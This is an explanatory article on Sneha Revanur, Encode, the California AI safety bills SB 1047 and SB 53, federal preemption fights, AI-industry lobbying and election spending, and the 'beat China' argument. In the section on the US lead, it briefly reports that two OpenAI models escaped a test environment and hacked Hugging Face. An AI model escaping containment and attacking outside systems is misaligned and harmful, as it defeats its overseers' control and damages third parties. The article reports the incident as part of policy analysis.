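# Sneha Revanur and Encode on AI industry lobbying and the argument about beating China

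## Who Revanur and Encode are, and the laws they fought over

Sneha Revanur is an American advocate for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) and the founder and president of Encode, a nonprofit that lobbies state legislatures and Congress for AI safety laws. Encode co-sponsored two California bills on catastrophic risks from AI: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025. It has also campaigned against federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject.

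Revanur and her colleagues argue that AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to block modest rules, and have used talk of a race with China for the same purpose. Companies and investors reply that differing state laws would slow American developers and help China. Both claims depend partly on what the bills required and how far attempts to preempt state laws got.

### From a student campaign to a lobbying group

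According to Encode's *80,000 Hours Podcast* (2026), a page introducing an interview with her, Revanur started the group, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student. It first campaigned against Proposition 25, a measure on California's November 2020 ballot that would have replaced cash bail with pretrial risk assessments, tools that try to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) cites research that these tools reproduce biases of race, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. About 56% of voters rejected the measure, though the result alone does not show how much the students contributed to it.

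In those years Revanur expected society to hand more and more decisions to AI, with criminal justice as her main example. In May 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, that she had feared the software would not be good enough for the authority people gave it. She now worries instead that society underestimates what AI will be able to do and is failing to prepare. Friends had tried to persuade her of this without much success. She changed her mind when she used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released during her first year of college, and saw that she had dismissed their view because she doubted how capable the technology would become.

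Encode began as a network of unpaid high school and college students who could, for example, get many people in one state to call their member of Congress. Revanur found it hard to turn this into political results. She also came to doubt that she could claim to speak for the public on AI, since people's opinions on it vary so much and are often vague. Encode now has professional staff, including general counsel Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and head of public policy Adam Billen. It recruits groups that already have settled views, such as child-safety organizations, and lets them make their own case.

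Encode's first money came from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center. This account is secondhand, comes from a critic, and doesn't show who funds Encode today.

### What a co-sponsor does in California

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. California calls that member the author, and the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, describe the job from the lobbyist's side. The sponsor researches the problem, often drafts the language, finds a legislator to carry the bill, meets committee staff and the governor's office, and negotiates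 with opponents. In their view, the sponsor's lobbyist effectively becomes an extension of the legislator's staff.

This gave Encode access that outside groups rarely have. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that her group was present for many of the negotiations on both bills, but she credited the main decisions to the bills' author, State Senator Scott Wiener. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Encode as one of three sponsors of SB 53, with Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode's own contribution is therefore hard to isolate.

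### What SB 1047 and SB 53 required

Both bills cover frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, and identify them by the amount of computation used in training. Their requirements for developers differ. The table compares the version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed with the version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that Newsom signed.

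| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | Over 10^26 operations in training |
| Developers covered | Anyone training such a model | Anyone training such a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from listed causes | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
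| Limit on release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Top civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 also covered developers who fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A startup that built a product on another company's model without meeting both thresholds would have had none of the developer's duties. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the cost thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

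Before training a model, a developer had to have safeguards against its theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with sensitive parts redacted. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, very destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes that a model carried out with limited human oversight, and comparably grave harms. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

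Revanur thinks that the word "liability" itself provoked much of the opposition, and points out that SB 1047 did not propose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it has been. The bill's text supports her, since its standard was "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. However, the bill described these considerations as relevant "but not conclusive", so a company that matched its rivals' practice would have had good evidence in its favor but no guarantee. This lends some support to the complaint that developers could not know in advance what would satisfy the law.

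The percentage penalties applied when a violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model at the $100 million threshold, they were at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The state's Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, or a court order against a developer in violation, and the text did not require an accident to happen before a court could issue that order.

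The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it a month later, after opponents including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against it. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis of SB 53. Revanur regards SB 53 as a delayed result of SB 1047, because the work on the earlier bill had built the coalition and brought the subject to the governor's attention. The sequence fits her account, although she grants that alarm about newer AI models had also made the legislature more receptive.

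SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. The bill prescribes no particular standard for these documents, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, so the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The state can punish a company for failing to publish the documents, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement, or breaching its own framework. One weakness is that a company that promises little in its framework is less likely to breach it.

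The committee's analysis also listed changes Wiener had made to earlier drafts "to address opposition concerns". He had dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Revanur regrets the loss of the audits but considers it a success that the law covers models that companies use internally and have not released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for such use, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential.

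Revanur concedes that many companies were already publishing safety plans. The California Legislature found the same in the law's preamble, but added that not all of the companies reported consistently. Revanur sees a greater gain in California building an office and a staff that could act quickly if the federal government did not.

Both bills have a clause stating that they do not apply where federal law preempts them. Congress could therefore override SB 53 even if California does not repeal it.

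### The attempts at preemption, 2025–2026

The first attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and the budget became law without it.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language. They hoped to attach it to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. The final bill did not include it.

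President Donald Trump then turned to executive power, citing competition with China among his reasons. His Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband program. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because preemption requires a federal statute or a rule authorized by one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts that Alan Butler, EPIC's director, made that objection within days. Lawsuits and the loss of funds can still pressure a state.

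In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to the public, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. The timing suggests that the suits caused the change, but does not prove it.

Several proposals followed in 2026:

- On March 20 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, presented a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
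- On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement under which existing federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the agency has no such authority.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the moratorium. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reports. These areas cover nearly everything in SB 53 and in the audit requirement that the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026. State laws protecting minors and rules for companies that merely use AI would survive. On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This matters a good deal to Encode because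 only a federal floor would let states keep raising the standard.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws as a class. Broadband Breakfast said it was unclear whether the Justice Department's task force or the trade commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acts, and who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to persist but sees a possible opening for a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

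### The coalition against preemption

Encode fought these measures largely by organizing others. It and Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy nonprofit, helped build a coalition of more than 200 groups, and Billen runs monthly calls to coordinate the allies. Revanur described the members to 80,000 Hours as "extremely strange bedfellows": social conservatives, mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and singers and actors who want to stop others from cloning their voices.

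In a letter to Congress, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states asked it to drop the moratorium. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led the effort, and Encode publicized it. The letter and Billen's statement supporting it focused more on children's online safety, fraud against the elderly and deepfake pornography than on catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 53. State laws already addressed the first three, and Congress had offered nothing to replace those laws. The moratorium threatened all these laws, so people with no interest in frontier models also had reasons to oppose it.

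Revanur said of the coalition that it is much easier to rally people with very different goals against a common enemy than to get them to support the same thing. She added that advocates of preemption had the harder task, because they had to agree among themselves on what federal rules to offer in exchange. Encode can show that it worked steadily on the issue, but not that its work decided the Senate's vote.

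A bill with floor preemption would test the alliance in a new way. Revanur says Encode wants a federal law stronger than those of California and Illinois, with more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. To pass such a law, the groups that joined to stop preemption would have to agree on a text they could support.

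## The charge that industry money blocked and weakened safety rules

In September 2024, with SB 1047 on Newsom's desk, Revanur and the actor Jason George (2024) accused AI companies in *Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety* of fighting a bill that asked for much of what they had already promised. Developers had volunteered for similar testing and safeguards at White House summits and in Seoul. Yet the two wrote that these companies "resist being held accountable if they fail to keep their promises". They called some companies' threats to leave California "nonsense" and cited Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who had dismissed such talk as "theater".

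By May 2026 Revanur was complaining more about the industry's power than its hypocrisy. She told 80,000 Hours that advocates could build relationships and make a sensible case, but "you're still going to get clobbered by industry". The big technology companies' lobbyists had known legislators for five, ten or fifteen years from fights unrelated to AI, while Encode had only recently arrived.

The complaint about promises fits some opponents better than others. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, writing for CalMatters (2024), directed it at Google and Meta, which had made such promises. a16z, as an investor, had made none. A company could also keep a promise to test its models and still object to penalties, audits and lawsuits. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development". More than 130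 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator complained that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

### The dispute over what SB 1047 said

The angriest exchange was over whether developers could go to jail. Y Combinator wrote in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". a16z said the bill would impose civil "and in some cases criminal liability" on them. The draft at the time required developers to certify a model's risks to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024) replied on July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a wrong prediction or an honest mistake would not count.

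Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later, conceding that he was "generally correct" about perjury but arguing that the officer who signed would have to judge how large a harm might be and how likely the safeguards were to fail. Because nobody can estimate these things precisely, it said, startups' lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

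Wiener was right about the law. Failing to foresee misuse is not lying, so Y Combinator's claim was false. a16z's narrower statement was literally true, though it probably led founders to overestimate the danger. The firm's practical point about vague certificates was reasonable. Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August, and the bill that reached Newsom had no criminal penalties.

On other points each side was partly right:

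- **Startups.** Wiener said that only models costing over $100 million to train were covered, and so no startups. a16z replied that several of its startups had raised more than that, and that the draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The second objection was sound, and the final text added a $10 million minimum. The first was weaker, since a company does not spend all its funding on training one model.
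- **Liability.** Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. a16z pointed out that a court could order a model's shutdown. In the version that passed, a court could act before any accident, so Wiener's description was too narrow for the final bill.
- **Leaving California.** Wiener said that moving would not help, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. a16z found no such link to California in the text and expected the law to stop at the state's borders.

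Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies might "simply not release models in California", as Meta had recently decided to do with some models in Europe. This was more plausible than the threat to leave, since withholding a product is much easier than moving a company. Because of the veto, nobody learned whether any developer would have done either.

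### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom wrote that SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also worried that it could curtail innovation. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that he supported its safety aims.

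Some supporters of the bill blamed money instead. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed out that a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. The Guardian's opinion piece *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians* emphasized a letter in which eight California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto. An a16z partner published the letter first, and its three leading signers had together taken more than $4 million in industry contributions. The piece also cited polls in which most Californians supported the bill. Groups sympathetic to the bill had run or paid for all of them, but one of these pollsters still found 62% support when it worked with an opponent of the bill to test the arguments against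 it.

All this shows that opponents had access to Newsom and that his decision went against public opinion, but not that they changed his mind. His main stated reason, that the bill left out small models, doesn't fully explain the decision, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and also leaves them out. The main difference was in what developers had to do, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the gap in coverage. Their lobbyists had stressed that burden, but he could have worried about it without them.

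### Audits, from SB 53 to Illinois

The evidence that opposition weakened a bill is stronger for SB 53, because the legislature's analysis attributed the removal of the independent audits to opponents' concerns. Revanur considered the audits central to the original bill. Without them, the state depends mostly on what companies report about themselves. Albergotti (2025) says in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed even this more modest bill as the first step down a slippery slope. Revanur says, based on what Encode knew of conversations in Sacramento, that OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition but kept lobbying against the bill.

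The companies did not get everything they wanted. Revanur says industry tried to remove the rules on models that companies use internally, and that Encode and its allies kept them in through hard negotiating. She values these rules because the most capable models are often not yet available to the public. The law also gives employees a secure way to warn the state about these models. ArcaMax reported that Newsom said of the bill, "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry". But the law may require little new work from the largest companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning think tank, said these companies believed their existing documents were largely what the law required, according to the Times of San Diego (2025).

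Illinois then revived the audit requirement in a law signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. OpenAI supported the law, although it had opposed audits in California. Revanur thinks the company changed its position partly because its employees had begun to notice and criticize its political work, and partly because outside pressure was growing and fighting all regulation had not worked.

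Revanur also sees Illinois as evidence against the worry that a weak California law would become the most that anyone else would require. The dates support her, since the audits that Wiener gave up in SB 53 would not have begun until 2030, and the companies that avoided them in California now face audits in Illinois two years sooner.

### The OpenAI subpoena

Encode had spent months criticizing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company when, in early 2025, it filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the plan. Late that summer, as SB 53 neared its final votes, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, during dinner and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also served Encode at its corporate address. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that serving a general counsel personally is unusual. She and her colleagues feared that OpenAI would obtain their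 texts and their conversations with legislators about the bill.

OpenAI described the subpoena as routine litigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied publicly that Encode had sided with Musk in the case, and that this raised questions about who was funding the group. A company that Musk is suing has an obvious interest in knowing whether he pays the groups that support him in court, but that interest would not extend to Encode's work on a state bill. The timing doesn't settle whether the subpoena was routine, because the lawsuit was also reaching a decisive stage, as Revanur herself said.

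Revanur's public statement at the time was surprisingly mild. She called OpenAI's concern about collusion reasonable, and said the company wanted "to be a force for good" and was critical to American dominance. When her interviewer suggested that this read like an attempt to appease OpenAI, Revanur answered that she had also said the company had fallen well below the standards it should meet. She added that she wanted to be able to work with it later, since Encode meets its lobbyists in every state where it supports a bill. She thinks OpenAI's support for the Illinois law partly vindicated her. That support is consistent with her approach, but she also credits the company's employees, many of whom had sided with Encode over the subpoena.

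### Her argument about election money

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from a16z, Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws.

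Revanur doubts that the super PAC Leading the Future can buy the outcome it wants. She thinks money works in elections when it amplifies something the public already supports, or when nobody is paying attention. For the second case, her example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose candidates won about 90% of their races in 2024. Few people vote based on cryptocurrency policy, so a politician has little to lose by giving the industry what it wants. a16z was a leading funder of both super PACs, and some of the same strategists worked on both. Revanur thinks they expected the same plan to work on AI, an issue that already makes the public angry. In May 2026 she said that super PACs like Leading the Future looked more and more "like a paper tiger".

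This seems at odds with her complaint that industry money overwhelms advocates. Both can be true, because lobbyists work on the details of bills, which few voters follow, and by her own rule money should be powerful there. A harder problem is that Revanur also said few people would vote based on AI in 2026. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If voters were paying so little attention, Leading the Future should have done about as well as Fairshake. Her argument holds only if the public's dislike of AI can hurt a candidate even when AI is not a priority for voters, for instance because an opponent attacks the source of the money.

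A super PAC can also influence legislators without winning elections. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Legislators learn that the industry will target them if they lead a push for AI rules without it. Election results cannot measure how many bills this discourages.

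### What happened in the 2026 elections

An early success for Leading the Future in Texas fits Revanur's theory well. An arm of the group spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won a Republican congressional nomination in March. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but did not mention AI.

AI groups spent more on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District than on any other race. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. PACs that favor AI safety rules spent about $19 million supporting him, about $15 million of it from Public First, a network that received large donations from Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation.

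Leading the Future spent money to bring about the defeat, but probably didn't cause it. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Calvin pointed out that the network did not celebrate, and told Axios, "I think they know they were not responsible for it" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin. The result is just as awkward for the safety side, which lost despite having more than twice as much money and a position that most voters share.

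The table shows this race and several November contests, with figures from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
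| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

South Carolina best supports Revanur's argument. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and attacked her for the industry's help. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

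Leading the Future also held back. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, well under a third of what it had announced at its launch. It received no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected. An analysis in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million for the general election into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Declared campaign spending may understate the total, since the network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Because the network mostly avoided close races, it is hard to tell from its record what its money could have done in them.

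The comparison with Fairshake has also weakened. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that Fairshake inflates its success rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and it spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost. Cryptocurrency had not become a major issue for voters, so public anger at an industry cannot fully explain losses like these. The losing candidates on whom each network spent the most in November were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won Congress. Revanur correctly predicted Leading the Future's weakness, but her explanation for it is less certain.

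### Money and interests on the safety side

Supporters of AI rules also have wealthy backers. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic said that "vast resources" had flowed to the other side. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network. By late June PACs on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million, while groups like Leading the Future had spent $22 million. In October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. Revanur's charge is therefore best read as applying to particular companies and investors, because another part of the industry funds supporters of AI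 rules.

Critics also tied SB 1047's backers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and effort into AI risk. They argued that a small, well-funded group had presented its own fears as public demand. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, confirms part of this account, reporting that a friend of its author once explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously. But the bill's origins do not explain its support in the legislature. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, and labor unions and actors later campaigned for it.

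a16z's most serious reply is that such rules entrench large companies. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the businesses it is supposed to control. Andreessen Horowitz argued that big software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle certificates and audits, while a startup has to pay outside counsel, and that the AI market would become more concentrated as a result. The firm had its own stake in the matter, with investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI.

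Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small companies that have to pay them, but SB 1047 exempted nearly all small companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI, the incumbents that should have gained from the bill, fought it. Anthropic's cautious support for the amended bill fits a16z's theory better, though it fits sincere concern about safety equally well. The theory is hardest to apply to SB 53, whose revenue threshold spares smaller companies most of its duties.

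## The industry's argument that state AI rules would help China

In full, the argument that state AI rules would help China has five steps:

1. Whichever country leads in AI will gain great economic and military power.
2. America's lead over China is small.
3. State AI laws slow American developers.
4. The same laws do little to slow Chinese developers, because American states can't easily enforce them in China.
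5. Congress should therefore override state laws, either with one national standard or with nothing in their place.

Most advocates have made only part of this argument. OpenAI came closest to making all of it, in a March 2025 submission to the White House.

### What winning would mean

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, published an essay against what he considered a panic about AI. "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance," he wrote (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). His reason was that he believed China sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that approach around the world. He wanted companies and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", according to Fortune (2023), and put the aim as "We win, they lose." He was arguing against restraints on AI in general, since SB 1047 did not exist yet.

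The argument is most persuasive to people who expect AI to surpass humans soon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out the reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, although they oppose a race. AI systems that help build better AI might improve very quickly, and the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive advantage. A lead of a few months would then matter enormously, and so would a law that delayed a developer by that long. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI.

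Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Some of his advisers have meant something more ordinary by winning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as saying that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". If winning means selling and spreading American products, a short delay to one model matters much less. This view weakens the case against a law like SB 53, though rules for businesses that use AI could still slow its adoption in the United States.

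### From a narrow lead to state law

In its August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, making it "the worst time" for new burdens. The firm also warned that developers might leave for other states or countries, including China. It cited companies that had moved or expanded to places like Texas and North Carolina, and products that Apple and Meta had withheld from the European Union. These examples make a move within America plausible, but they don't support the idea that developers would go to China. Later that month, OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill and said it supported federal regulation that would keep the United States in the lead.

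Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the broader case when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. He wrote that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". As evidence he cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, though he rated it "at best on par with several US models". He listed among China's advantages its government's power to marshal money, energy and talent, and the "regulatory arbitrage" that American states were creating. By this he meant that Chinese companies would gain from rules that burdened only their competitors. He argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The text of SB 53 covers anyone who trains a large enough model, so the difference he described lies in enforcement.

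Lehane proposed that companies voluntarily share information about risks with the federal government in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

His request to Newsom that August, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), was more modest. He asked only that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He repeated that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors, and he asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if similar regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which by his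 account already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, a California law would have required some duplicated paperwork from OpenAI but probably would not have slowed it much in the race with China.

A year later, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity. It also said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is better evidence that safety work can slow a leading developer than anything in its 2025 letters. However, OpenAI was describing security measures it had adopted after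 an accident, which demand far more than the disclosures in SB 53.

### One costly law, or many differing ones

Critics of state regulation often conflate two complaints. The first is that a single law such as SB 53 costs too much, and the second is that many differing state laws cost too much in total, even if each is reasonable. Omaar makes only the second complaint in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. Omaar praises SB 53's incident reports and whistleblower protections, and says the law could have been "imperfect but genuine progress" if it were federal. Omaar's objection is that other states will copy the idea but not the details, as they did with privacy laws.

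In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a16z executives Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law and large companies' by less than 5%. But that law set common rules across the European Union, so the study does not support the complaint about differing laws. If anything, it suggests that one national standard could also be expensive. The study is also a poor guide to SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements.

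The usual evidence that state AI laws differ is the number of bills. In March 2025 OpenAI put it at "781 and counting". By May, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer were citing 1,000 in Lawfare. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In his testimony to Congress that September, *Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025), he counted almost 50 pending measures in California and more than 130 in New York. R Street's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* cites a 2024 survey of state proposals that found 57 definitions of "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system".

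These are mostly proposals, and many have little to do with developing advanced AI. OpenAI (2025) itself warned only of "some subset of the 1,000" becoming law. States enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024, according to Perault and Ramaswamy, who concede that many such laws police harmful uses within a state and raise no constitutional problem. Their example is a New York proposal to impose liability for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, lists deepfakes and digital watermarks among the bills' main subjects. Free State Foundation (2026), which wants Congress to replace the patchwork of state rules, counts as part of it a Vermont rule requiring campaigns to label AI videos of candidates. Such a rule may be inconvenient, but it doesn't slow the training of a frontier model. Very few enacted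 state laws are aimed at frontier developers, and those are chiefly in California, New York and Illinois.

Frazier and Thierer's example of audits is a better argument than the count. If several states required audits, a developer might have to hire different auditors in different states to judge the same model by different measures. The cost would grow with every state that joined, whereas a company can often meet two differing disclosure rules by following the stricter one. The duplication is still a prediction, because the Illinois audit law dates only from July 2026.

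Thierer also complains that one or two large states will in effect set the rules for everyone, because companies will follow the strictest rules. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of a patchwork of state laws. If every company follows California's rules, the country has one standard, and the remaining objection is that Californians chose it. Omaar avoids this problem by denying that California's law would create uniformity.

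Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of the total cost. ACT (2025), a trade group that wants Congress to override conflicting state laws, admits that the full financial impact "remains unclear". Thierer quotes three Democratic governors who shared the industry's worry: Ned Lamont of Connecticut, Kathy Hochul of New York and Jared Polis of Colorado. Polis signed his state's AI law while warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime".

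The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is the hardest to connect with China. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, shares a16z's worry about startups and argues that shutting them out of the market harms national security. But the companies at the front of any race with China are mostly large ones, such as OpenAI and Google. For state laws to make America lose its lead, they would have to slow those companies or keep out a startup that would have overtaken them. State laws could keep out such a startup, and a16z has reason to care about that, but it would take years to affect the race.

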